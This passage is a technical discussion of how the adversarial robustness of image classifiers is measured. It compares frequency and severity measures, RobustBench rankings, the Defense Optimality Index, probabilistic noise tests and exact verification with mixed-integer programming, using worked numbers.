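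Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with part of this. He argues that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between networks, not on what fraction of possible inputs cause them. The fast gradient sign method tries only one point near each image, yet it fools most undefended networks very reliably. A network with a slightly higher ordinary error rate could therefore be safer if its errors were harder to exploit.

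He proposes weighing ordinary accuracy against robust accuracy by how often an attacker is present. If that share is a, the expected accuracy is (1 − a) × accuracy + a × robust accuracy. Two networks are equally good when

a = accuracy lost ÷ (accuracy lost + robust accuracy gained)

In a comparison that the paper reproduces, a network trained with adversarial logit pairing is better than an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. The calculation assumes that attackers keep to the small changes used in the test, so it does not answer the main objection. But a security team can use it to decide how much accuracy to give up for a lower adversarial frequency.

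The two views are easier to reconcile for research than for security. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small changes as an easily evaluated toy problem, hoping that solutions would carry over to other problems. Frequency is a sensible measure of progress on that toy problem. But solutions have mostly not carried over. Gilmer and colleagues note that the best ones essentially optimize the measure itself and don't seem to help against other kinds of attack.

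### Camera noise and lighting

Bastani and colleagues also mention changes that involve no attacker, such as a different camera lens, different lighting or successive frames of a video. In these cases the nearest adversarial example may hardly matter, because such changes are unlikely to produce it by chance.

A linear classifier shows how much more a worst-case change can do than a random one. Suppose its 784 weights are all +1 or −1 and the correct label leads by 3,920 points. Moving every pixel by 5 in the worst direction removes the lead, since 5 × 784 = 3,920, so ρ is 5. If every pixel instead moves by an independent random amount between −20 and 20, most of the effects cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is 20 × √(784 ÷ 3) = 323. Removing the lead would take a total of about 12 standard deviations, which almost never happens. The image therefore counts towards the frequency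 and makes the severity look bad, even though random noise up to four times as large as ρ would almost never change its label.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed measuring the probability of failure instead. Let s(x) be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one, so that the network fails when s(x) ≥ 0. For a random input X with distribution p, the measure is

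I = Pr[ s(X) ≥ 0 ]

For one image, p could be the uniform distribution over all changes within ε. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) define an image's adversarial density as the share of inputs around it that are adversarial examples. They illustrate two classifiers that frequency and severity rank in opposite order. The first classifier's nearest adversarial example is farther away, but it misclassifies most of the surrounding points. The second classifies most of them correctly despite having a closer adversarial example, so it is the better choice when the changes are random.

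Trying many random changes and counting the failures is a good way to estimate this probability when failures are common. If 3,000 random changes cause no failure, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. Much rarer failures require too many samples, so Webb and colleagues adapted a method called multi-level splitting. It starts with a set of random inputs and keeps the 10% that come closest to failure. It copies these until the set is full again, moves each copy around at random without letting it get further from failure than that round's cutoff, and repeats. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. If 30% of the inputs fail after six rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or three in ten million.

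The splitting method was tested on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had specified 500 properties for the network, and exact methods had shown that 172 of them could be violated. Plain counting, with ten billion random samples per property, found no violation for 8 of the 172. Splitting found violations for all 172, using sets of 10,000 inputs, and typically took three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain counting. Both methods correctly estimated a probability of zero for the other 328. On larger networks, where no exact answer is available, an estimate of zero means only that the probability is below a chosen floor.

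Webb and colleagues say that their measure may be unsuitable when there is an effective attacker, because the distance to the closest failure may then matter more. Baluta and colleagues nevertheless suggest that density can stand in for distance when one compares networks. For 25 images on each of 38 networks, they found the largest change at which the density was still certifiably low, at about one in a thousand. Within each network, they then correlated these values with the smallest successful changes that two attacks had found. The correlation averaged 0.86 for one attack and 0.84 for the other, but was as low as 0.39 for one network. These results suggest that images which resist noise also tend to resist attacks on the same network, but not that a network with a lower density is harder to attack than another.

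Nori, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, later argued for a measure based on probability. In *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), Mangal, Nori and Orso consider worst-case robustness too strong a requirement where nobody is attacking. They propose drawing pairs of similar inputs from the real world and requiring the network's outputs to be similar for nearly all pairs. The paper reports no experiments, but it raises an important problem with uniform noise. Better lighting may brighten every pixel of a face by 40, which independent changes of up to 20 per pixel would never do. A test that uses the wrong kind of noise can therefore miss important failures. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses this problem with a conservative estimator for cases where the distribution of changes is unknown.

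### How different the rankings can be

Testing networks with random changes instead of worst-case ones can reverse their ranking. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 networks under attacks and random noise. The table below shows three networks with the same architecture, trained on CIFAR-10 in different ways. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks. The noise columns give the share of correct answers that survive uniform random changes of up to 0.03 or 0.08 on the 0 to 1 scale (about 8 or 20 on the 0 to 255 scale).

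| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Answers surviving noise of 8 | Answers surviving noise of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 76.19% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 90.92% |
| With adversarial examples | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 97.89% |

The attacks fool the ordinary network on every image it originally gets right, so its adversarial frequency at the attacks' threshold is at least 94.85%. Yet noise of magnitude 8 changes fewer than 3% of its correct answers.

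The benchmark's authors conclude that adversarial training improves resistance to noise "for free", and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. But the last two columns leave out ordinary mistakes. Multiplying them by accuracy gives the share of all images that the network gets right before the noise and after it:

| Training | Right with noise of 8 | Right with noise of 20 |
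|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% |
| With random noise | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| With adversarial examples | 83.5% | 82.1% |

By this measure, the network trained with random noise does best at both noise levels. The network trained on adversarial examples is the only one with any robust accuracy, but at a noise of 8 it does worse than the network with ordinary training. If a camera produces only this kind of noise and nobody attacks, a designer who chose by adversarial frequency would pick the worst of the three.

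Goodfellow's calculation shows how common attacks would have to be to justify that choice. Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by 11.0 points and raises accuracy under attack by 46.3 points, so it is better than ordinary training if attackers are present more than 11.0 ÷ 57.4 = 19% of the time. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the gain counts ten times as much and the threshold falls to 2.3%. The lower figure is probably more realistic for a login that protects something valuable.

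An average over random changes can also hide the fact that failures are concentrated in a few images. Under noise of 8, the ordinary network fails on 2.4% of the changes to images it initially gets right. But for 10.2% of those images it fails on more than 1% of the changes, and for 5.0% it fails on more than 10%. At a login, the same few users would keep getting rejected. A security team would therefore want to see both the average and the share of images whose failure rate exceeds a set tolerance, which is the counterpart of adversarial frequency for random noise.

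In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) deliberately give up some worst-case robustness. Their method trains on adversarial examples from a noisy search and gives less weight to the most damaging ones. On CIFAR-10, their network got 32.5% of the images right under a standard attack, against 45.8% for one trained with the usual adversarial method. Under random changes with a scale of 0.2, it got 80.6% right, against 77.0%. At half that scale, its advantage shrank to 0.3 points. This is a large loss of worst-case robustness for a modest gain, and it makes sense only where large random changes are common and attackers are rare.

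### When frequency deserves priority

Frequency is the right measure to put first if all of the following are true:

- The attacker has to work with an input that someone else chose, and gets only a few attempts.
- Most attackers can make changes close to ε, and something stops them from making larger ones.
- The evaluation counts only the changes of answer that do harm, on inputs like those the system will receive.
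- The search behind the figures is strong enough that a low frequency does not just reflect missed failures.

Researchers who compare training methods can impose the first two conditions as rules of the test. A face login rarely meets them, because attackers can usually choose their photos and have little reason to keep the changes small. The example by Bastani and colleagues therefore supports their claim poorly, but this does not mean that severity should come first. Severity matters when budgets vary or searches are imperfect, and, like frequency, it ignores everything beyond ε.

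If attackers' budgets vary but the other conditions hold, the team can check whether the two measures agree. When the network with the lower frequency also has the better severity, its φ(1 − μ/ε) is lower too, so it is the safer choice both against attackers who can all use the full ε and against attackers whose budgets are spread evenly below it. The team has to estimate what its attackers can do only when the measures disagree, as they do for J and K.

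## Public leaderboards that rank models at one threshold

A security team can estimate what its own attackers can do, but a public ranking serves readers who face many different attackers. The best-known ranking, RobustBench, handles this by fixing one threshold for each of its lists and ranking classifiers by robust accuracy at that threshold. It therefore measures frequency but not severity. Scionis and colleagues want to rank models by the whole curve of robust accuracy across thresholds instead, but their index mostly measures severity and captures little about frequency.

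### How RobustBench scores a model

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, wanted to track real progress in a field with thousands of papers, where it was often unclear which defences worked. They test every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks:

- The first is projected gradient descent with a step size that adjusts itself. It tries to increase the loss normally used in training.
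- The second is the same search with a different loss, which depends on the gaps between the labels' scores and does not change if all the scores are rescaled.
- Fast Adaptive Boundary is a minimum-norm attack.
- Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and needs only the network's outputs.

Each attack receives only the images that the earlier ones failed to fool the model on. The project's guide shows a short run of the first two attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 images, 46 of which the model classifies correctly. The first attack fools it on 19 of those 46, and the second on one of the remaining 27, so robust accuracy is 26 ÷ 50 = 52%. A simpler version of projected gradient descent had given 58%.

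For each image, the test records only whether some attack succeeded within the threshold. This gives robust accuracy, and therefore frequency, apart from the stable mistakes. It doesn't give severity, because three of the four attacks use a fixed limit on the size of the change. The largest change in the 50-image run was 8/255, exactly the threshold, and averaging such changes would give a severity close to 8/255 for almost every model. Fast Adaptive Boundary looks for small changes, but it is not run on images where the first two attacks have already succeeded, which are usually the great majority of the vulnerable ones.

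A standard test can overestimate the robustness of an unusual defence. RobustBench therefore accepts only models that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not solve an optimization problem while classifying. Models that break these rules often obstruct gradient-based attacks without being more robust. RobustBench also invites researchers to submit stronger attacks, and it ranks each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for it.

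Counting attacks other than AutoAttack changes the RobustBench rankings. The second-placed model on the CIFAR-10 list would be first if ranked by its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which is 75.28%. It contains an extra operation that hampers the gradients, and its robust accuracy fell to 73.10% when attackers replaced that operation's gradient with an approximation. Another model fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers reused adversarial examples made for the model on which it was based. The second-placed model on another RobustBench list would also be first if only AutoAttack counted.

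### Where robust accuracy stands

In April 2026, a model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) topped the CIFAR-10 list at an L-infinity threshold of 8/255. For ImageNet, where the threshold is 4/255, the latest list in the project's files comes from Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. Those files last changed on 31 March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks software projects.

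| List | Top model's accuracy | Robust accuracy | Right answers overturned | Possible range of adversarial frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0% | 20.0% to 26.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 18.9% | 18.9% to 40.3% |

The last two columns follow from the first two. The share of right answers overturned is accuracy minus robust accuracy. Adversarial frequency can exceed that share by up to the ordinary error rate, which is more than a fifth for the ImageNet model. Stronger attacks could still make all of these figures worse. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

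The top two entries on each list are close. On the CIFAR-10 list, they are 0.61 points apart, or 61 of 10,000 images, which is about one standard error if we treat the two results as independent. On the ImageNet list, the gap is 0.12 points, or six of 5,000 images. The CIFAR-10 list has no entries newer than 2024, so its top entry may not be the best result so far.

Over longer periods, the shared threshold makes progress easy to see. The best-known early network trained on adversarial examples, published in 2018, has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The best score on RobustBench was 65.87% around the end of 2020 and is now 73.71%. Scores have also risen within a single architecture. WideResNet-70-16, a large network, reached 57.14% in 2020 without extra training data, 66.10% in 2021 with 100 million synthetic images, and 70.69% in 2023 with 50 million images from a better generator. Much of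 that gain presumably comes from the data. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) similarly links the records on CIFAR-10 to extra data, and strong results on ImageNet to larger models.

These comparisons would not work if each paper chose its own ε, because a slightly smaller threshold can make a model look better. RobustBench marks the entries that use 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. A common threshold also helps researchers who are not building defences. Salvatore and colleagues used AutoAttack at 8/255 to test a theory of why adversarial examples exist. The theory predicts lower robust accuracy when the set of images to which a network confidently gives a label has more dimensions, and they found this pattern across 18 networks.

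### From a pool of attacks to a curve

Scionis and colleagues start with seven minimum-norm attacks, though not every attack works with every distance measure. They run each attack in its basic form and again with the search directed towards each of the nine most likely wrong labels, whereas the 2016 experiment on LeNet tried only one label. For most attacks, they add five runs from random starting points.

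For each image, they keep the smallest distance that any attack found:

d(x) = min over all attacks a of dₐ(x)

A made-up example with four images shows why this helps:

| Image | First attack | Second attack | Smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 | 21 | 16 |
| 4 | 25 | 18 | 18 |

At a threshold of 20, each attack alone fools the network on three images, but together they fool it on all four.

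Scionis and colleagues call the robust accuracy curve given by these smallest distances the attack frontier. They grade each attack against it with an index from AttackBench, a 2025 benchmark that compares attacks. The index is the area under one attack's frequency curve divided by the area under the pool's. Both areas are measured up to the distance at which the pool has fooled the network on every image, which is 18 in the example. The first attack's area is (14 + 5 + 2 + 0) ÷ 4 = 5.25 and the pool's is (14 + 8 + 2 + 0) ÷ 4 = 6, so the first attack's index is 87.5%. The second attack's index is 79%.

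Running the entire pool of attacks on every new model would be slow, so Scionis and colleagues build smaller sets. They measure computation in queries, each a forward or backward pass through the network. They start with no attacks and repeatedly add queries to whichever attack raises the average index most per extra query, saving the set at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger set extends the smaller ones, so a user can start with the smallest and continue later.

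The sets were chosen using 17 models and tested on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per model. The average index on the new models was within 0.4 percentage points of that on the original 17. The sets therefore don't seem to have overfitted to the original models, although all the models come from the same few years of research.

### The comparison with AutoAttack

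Each AutoAttack run gives one point on the curve. To compare whole curves, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten thresholds for each model and joined the points with straight lines. They also compared robust accuracy at only the usual threshold. The table shows the results for the 13 new models with 12,000 queries. L1 distance is the sum of the changes to all pixel values.

| Distance | Models on which the new set matched or beat AutoAttack, whole curve | The same, usual threshold only | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack, usual threshold |
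|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 13 minus 1 = 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L-infinity | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The clearest gain is for L2 distance, where one ImageNet model had a robust accuracy of 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new set. For that model, the single-threshold evaluation had missed almost five percentage points of failures even at the threshold it was designed for.

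For L-infinity distance, which the main RobustBench lists use, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at its own threshold on eight of the 13 models. The largest difference was 0.9 points. Adding AutoAttack's successes would therefore lower the attack frontier. The whole-curve results for L-infinity also call for some caution, because the indexes of both methods are mostly above 99%, and joining ten points with straight lines introduces an error that can favour either method, depending on how the curve bends.

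### Models that change places

Scionis and colleagues then used AutoAttack to rank the models at ten thresholds. Under L2 distance, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking. Under L-infinity distance, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places.

These counts make the rankings look more unstable than they are. At the usual L2 threshold of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 models have robust accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%. With 1,000 images, the standard error of each is about 1.5 points, so a very small difference can move a model past several others. At thresholds near zero, the ranking is almost the same as one by ordinary accuracy. Many of the models were also trained against L-infinity changes, so the L2 ranking partly compares them on a task they weren't designed for.

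Two of the CIFAR-10 models, C9 and C19, differ in robust accuracy by far more than chance could explain. C9 was trained to resist L1, L2 and L-infinity changes together. C19 was trained to resist only L-infinity changes, with extra images from a diffusion model (a type of image generator). Under AutoAttack at an L2 distance of 0.5, robust accuracy is 58.9% for C9 and 71.1% for C19, but at larger distances C9 is the more robust model.

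The reversal matters if it happens at a distance that still counts as small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. An L2 distance of 0.5, spread evenly over all of them, changes each by 0.5 ÷ √3072 = 0.009, or 2.3 on the 0 to 255 scale. The L-infinity list allows every value to change by up to 8 on that scale, for an L2 distance of up to about 1.7. Someone who accepts 8/255 as small therefore has little reason to ignore every L2 change above 0.5.

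### What the Defense Optimality Index measures

To rank models without choosing ε, Scionis and colleagues construct an ideal model from the ones they tested. Its distance for each image is the largest that any of those models achieved. They call its robust accuracy curve the defence frontier. A model's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its own robust accuracy curve divided by the area under the frontier, with both areas measured up to the distance at which the frontier reaches zero. A score of 100% would mean that no other tested model did better on any image.

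The area combines frequency with severity. Let a be ordinary accuracy, φ the share of images whose right answers a change of up to ε can overturn, and μ the average distance for those images. Then the area under the robust accuracy curve up to ε is

a × ε − φ × (ε − μ)

At a moderate ε, both φ and μ affect the result. But the index uses a much larger upper limit, at which even the best model for each image has failed. Every right answer has then been overturned, so φ = a and the area becomes

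a × ε − a × (ε − μ) = a × μ

Frequency no longer appears in the score. Apart from a scale factor set by the ideal model, the score is ordinary accuracy times the average distance for the images the model gets right. This equals the average distance over all images if mistakes count as zero. Adding a very robust model to the pool could lower the other models' scores, but it could not change their order.

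RobustBench thus ranks models almost purely by frequency at one threshold, while the index ranks them by accuracy and severity at a threshold so large that it excludes nothing. The advantage of the index is that it can distinguish a model that resists changes up to 8/255 and fails just beyond from one that resists much larger changes, which RobustBench cannot do. The disadvantage is that very large distances can determine the ranking, even if nobody would call such changes small. Bastani and colleagues left robust inputs out of severity for this reason.

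Two fictitious models with four images each show what the score can hide:

| Model | Distances | Average distance | Index | Images fooled at 4 | Images fooled at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2, 2, 10, 10 | 6 | 75% | 2 | 2 |
| N | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 75% | 0 | 4 |

The ideal model has distances of 6, 6, 10 and 10, which average 8, so both models score 6 ÷ 8 = 75%. But attackers limited to a distance of 4 can't fool N on any image, while attackers who can reach 8 can fool it on all of them. M fails on the same two images in both cases.

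C9 and C19 are a real pair of this kind. Their indexes under L2 distance are 60.4% and 59.5%. Because the index is proportional to the average distance, fooling C9 takes changes only about 1.5% larger on average than fooling C19. Yet at a distance of 0.5, C19 is ahead by 12 points.

A second pair of models, C4 and C6, is close at the usual threshold but further apart on the index. Their L-infinity robust accuracies at 8/255 are 67.8% and 66.5%, while their indexes are 83.8% and 87.7%, which puts C6 first among the 20 models. Fooling C6 takes changes about 4.7% larger on average, although C6 probably makes more mistakes on unaltered images. The RobustBench entries that appear to match the two models list accuracies on unaltered images of 92.16% for C4 and 88.74% for C6. If these are the same models, C6's advantage on correctly classified images is about 9%.

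Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area does not show where along the curve a model is robust, and they advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose. The index removes the need to choose ε, but users still have to choose how to measure distance, and that choice can matter more. C6 ranks first under L-infinity distance but sixteenth under L2, fourteenth under L1 and thirteenth under L0.

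Confusingly, a model's score can also rise when the query budget grows. C9's index under L0 distance went up from 60.8% to 64.6% when the budget rose from 4,000 to 12,000 queries. A larger budget can only reduce the distances found, so C9's average distance must have fallen by a smaller proportion than the ideal model's.

### How many changes work

*How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2023) keeps the threshold and introduces adversarial sparsity, which measures how hard it is to find a successful change when the attacker may search only a restricted set of directions. Neither robust accuracy nor the area measures this. Adversarial examples are plentiful around an image if a small random set of directions usually contains a successful change, and sparse if only a very large set does.

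Suppose two networks fail on the same images at the same distances, but one fails in half of all directions and the other in one direction out of a million. They have the same frequency, severity, curve and Defense Optimality Index. An attacker with full access to the network might fool both equally easily by using gradients to find the rare direction, but one who has to guess would do much better against the first network. Sparsity therefore complements frequency, but it is more informative about weak attackers than about strong ones.

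### What a single threshold does better

AutoAttack needs few queries when a model is weak. On a model with a robust accuracy of zero, it used about 190 queries per image, because the first attack succeeded almost at once and the other three were not needed. On a model with a robust accuracy of 67.8%, it used 6,691. These figures imply that an image which survives all four attacks takes about 9,800 queries, so nearly all the queries go to these images. No evaluation used more than 7,566 queries per image, well below the 12,000 of the largest new set. *RobustBench* aims to be as accurate as possible "within a reasonable computational budget", and AutoAttack does this well for one threshold.

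The new method can save queries when one model is clearly worse. More queries can only lower a model's curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, querying the new model further cannot change the result. Scionis and colleagues could reject C9 in favor of C6 under L-infinity distance, for example, after a third of the full number of queries.

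A fixed threshold also gives outside researchers a precise claim to test. Someone with a better attack needs to run it only at 8/255, and RobustBench can add the new result directly to the list. The threshold defines which attacks the score covers, which makes it easier to see what the score leaves out. In another example from the project's guide, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 74.4% of images with heavy artificial fog, while three models trained to resist L-infinity changes correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%. Such training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, but a model that ranks high on the L-infinity list may still do poorly on foggy images.

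For a user whose attackers cannot exceed an L2 distance of 0.5, the single threshold ranks C9 and C19 correctly and the index does not. A leaderboard could keep ranking models at one threshold and also publish the distance found for each image. Readers with a different threshold could then calculate frequency and severity themselves.

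## Small networks whose distances can be proved

The scores on RobustBench can only fall as researchers find better attacks, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. For a small enough network, a solver can either find an adversarial example within a given distance or prove that there is none. A proof sets a lower limit on the distance ρ, and an adversarial example sets an upper limit. When the two limits meet, they give ρ exactly.

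### Keeping both sides of every ReLU

The linear program that Bastani and colleagues used in 2016 kept each ReLU on the side of zero where the original image had put it. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, let the solver choose the side. Call the ReLU's input z and its output y, and suppose that z must lie between l and u for every image within the threshold, with l below zero and u above it. The solver gets an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four conditions:

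y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u × a

y ≤ z − l × (1 − a)

If a is 0, the third condition makes y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a is 1, the fourth condition becomes y ≤ z, which together with the second gives y = z. These are the two cases of the ReLU. Everything else in the problem is still linear, so the problem is called a mixed-integer linear program.

In the one-pixel example from the LeNet experiment, the 2016 program considers only a = 0 and returns a distance of 8. A mixed-integer solver also tries a = 1 and finds the true distance, 4.5.

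The solver starts by letting every a take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into an ordinary linear program that allows everything the network can do and some things it can't. If this program has no solution, the image is robust. Otherwise the solver picks one a, tries 0 and 1 separately, and keeps splitting the cases it cannot settle. n variables can produce 2ⁿ cases, so each additional variable can double the work.

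But many ReLUs don't need a variable. If u is zero or less, the ReLU is always off within the threshold, and if l is zero or more, it is always on. In the one-pixel example, the ReLU stays off until the pixel is 2 above its original value, so it needs no variable for any threshold up to 2. Tjeng and colleagues first calculate rough values of l and u by passing the range of possible pixel values through the network layer by layer. They then use linear programs to calculate tighter values, but only for ReLUs that could still be on or off. A larger threshold widens the ranges and leaves more ReLUs undecided.

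Solving time therefore depends more on the number of undecided ReLUs than on the size of the network. Two of the MNIST networks have 4,804 ReLUs each. For changes of up to 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale, the one trained with Wong and Kolter's method had 121 undecided ReLUs on average, and solving took 3.5 seconds per image. The one trained on adversarial examples averaged 546 undecided ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image.

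### Proved error rates

The table gives Tjeng and colleagues' results on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. A range means that the solver reached its time limit, usually 20 minutes per image, before settling some of the images. Semidefinite training and Wong and Kolter's method minimize different guaranteed upper bounds on the loss.

| Data and training | ReLUs | Threshold | Ordinary error | Error found by attack | Proved error | Seconds per image |
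|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Wong and Kolter | 4,804 | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 3.5 |
| MNIST, Wong and Kolter | 48,064 | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73% to 2.74% | 46 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 4,804 | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% to 7.21% | 136 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 400 | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 3.7 |
| MNIST, semidefinite | 500 | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36% to 30.81% | 312 |
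| MNIST, Wong and Kolter | 4,804 | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 7.3 |
| MNIST, Wong and Kolter | 4,804 | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 5.1 |
| MNIST, Wong and Kolter | 48,064 | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12% to 24.19% | 99 |
| MNIST, Wong and Kolter | 4,804 | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter | 6,244 | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84% to 50.20% | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter | 107,496 | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29% to 77.60% | 15 |

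The 4.38% in the first row was the first exact error rate for an MNIST classifier under L-infinity changes of up to 0.1. Running the solver on all 10,000 test images took about ten hours on eight processors.

These errors include ordinary mistakes, so the first row shows only that adversarial frequency is between 4.38 − 1.89 = 2.49% and 4.38%. Even a complete set of proofs can't narrow this range if the proofs concern the true label instead of the network's own answer.

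On the four networks with 4,804 ReLUs trained with Wong and Kolter's method, the attack, projected gradient descent, missed 11% of the right answers that a change could overturn at a threshold of 0.1, 18% at 0.2, 21% at 0.3 and 43% at 0.4. (These shares assume that the attack's successes include every ordinary mistake.) Tjeng and colleagues also compared the attack's success with the exact distances, using one random starting point per image. The attack nearly always succeeded when the distance was small, but much less often as the distance approached the threshold.

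This supports the earlier assumption about LeNet that a search mostly misses images close to the threshold. Tjeng and colleagues point out that training could also make a network look better than it is by moving as many adversarial examples as possible to just inside the threshold, where this attack tends to miss them.

The attack finds nearly equal errors, 4.11% and 4.10%, for the two networks with 4,804 ReLUs at a threshold of 0.1. The solver's results don't establish which network is better either, because the first network's exact error is 4.38% and the second's is only known to lie between 4.21% and 7.21%. However, they show that the second network could be considerably worse, which can't be seen from the attack's results.

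An improved upper limit can also be misleading on its own. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of the second-layer weights in the 500-ReLU network to zero. The upper limit fell from 30.8% to 18.3%, but the lower limit rose from 14.4% to 15.0%, so the network had become easier to analyse and may even have become less robust.

None of these results gives severity, because the solver only checked whether an adversarial example exists within the threshold. The same solver can also find the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and Tjeng and colleagues did this for 100 images on MNIST networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 units. They compared the exact distances with the lower limits from faster methods that don't examine every case. For L-infinity distance, the best of these limits was less than half the true distance. Such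 a method might prove a network robust only up to 0.05 when it is actually robust up to 0.1.

### Two-sided limits on both measures

Often a solver runs out of time on some images and gives only a range for the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Suppose the threshold is 20 and a test set has ten images. Two have exact distances of 5 and 12. For a third, a proof rules out adversarial examples closer than 15, and an attack has found one at 25. For a fourth, these limits are 18 and 30. Proofs show that the distances for the other six are greater than 20.

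The first two images are certainly vulnerable and the last six certainly robust, so frequency lies between 20% and 40%. Severity and the area under the frequency curve depend on which of the two uncertain images lie within 20, and where:

| Uncertain images within 20 | Frequency | Severity | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Only the one from 15 to 25 | 30% | 10.7 to 12.3 | 2.3 to 2.8 |
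| Only the one from 18 to 30 | 30% | 11.7 to 12.3 | 2.3 to 2.5 |
| Both | 40% | 12.5 to 14.25 | 2.3 to 3.0 |

Severity is therefore between (5 + 12) ÷ 2 = 8.5 and (5 + 12 + 20 + 20) ÷ 4 = 14.25. The best severity, 14.25, occurs only with the worst frequency, so it cannot occur with a frequency of 20%.

The lower limit on frequency counts the images with an adversarial example within ε, and the upper limit counts all images not proved robust up to ε. The largest possible severity is the average when every uncertain image is placed exactly at ε and every certainly vulnerable image at its upper limit. The calculation of the smallest starts with the certainly vulnerable images at their lower limits, then adds uncertain images in increasing order of their lower limits while each is below the current average. Here the uncertain images have lower limits of 15 and 18, both above the average of 8.5,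 so neither is added. If the first uncertain image had a lower limit of 3 instead of 15, adding it would reduce the smallest severity to (5 + 12 + 3) ÷ 3 = 6.7.

The true severity can lie outside the range between the values calculated from the attack's distances and from the proved ones. Those values are 8.5 and 12.5, but the true severity could be as high as 14.25. For frequency and the area, the two calculations give the correct limits, because each of these measures always moves in one direction when a distance grows.

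### How the distances are spread

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, argue that networks with similar robust accuracy can still differ in important ways, since the distances for many images may be just above the threshold for one network and far above it for another. They therefore estimated the whole distribution of distances for 12 ordinarily trained MNIST networks, using the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and leaving out those that a network misclassified.

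Bosman and colleagues allowed 200 possible thresholds between 0.001 and 0.399. A proof at one threshold also holds at all smaller ones, and an adversarial example at one threshold also counts at all larger ones, so a binary search needs to test only a few of the 200. They ran two attempts at a time, each for up to an hour, and stopped one if the other's result made it unnecessary. On the training images, the search averaged about 12 attempts and 3.5 hours of processor time per image. Of 2,301 distances, only 61 had an attempt that gave no answer between the largest threshold with a proof and the smallest with an adversarial example.

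For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the distances follow a bell curve and a long tail of images is very robust. The evidence for this exact shape is weak. When Bosman and colleagues repeated the test on 400 other images for five of the networks, it no longer supported a log-normal shape. They think the test is too strict for large samples of rounded distances. Another explanation is that the shape is only approximately log-normal, and 100 images are too few to detect the difference. Most of the networks they trained on adversarial examples also did not fit a log-normal distribution.

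The curves of these networks can cross. At a threshold of 0.012, the network called net was robust on 100% of its correctly classified training images, and relu_4_1024 on 93%. At 0.04, the shares were 49% and 66%. At some threshold in between, the two networks must have had about the same frequency, but net had the better severity because it had fewer failures at small distances.

The log-normal approximation gives an idea of how large such a difference can be. Let m be the median distance, s the standard deviation of the logarithms, and N(z) the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Then

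φ(ε) = N(z), where z = ln(ε ÷ m) ÷ s

μ(ε) = (mean distance) × N(z − s) ÷ N(z)

Two networks with the same frequency at ε have the same z, and their severities can differ only if s differs. Severity then indicates how widely the distances are spread.

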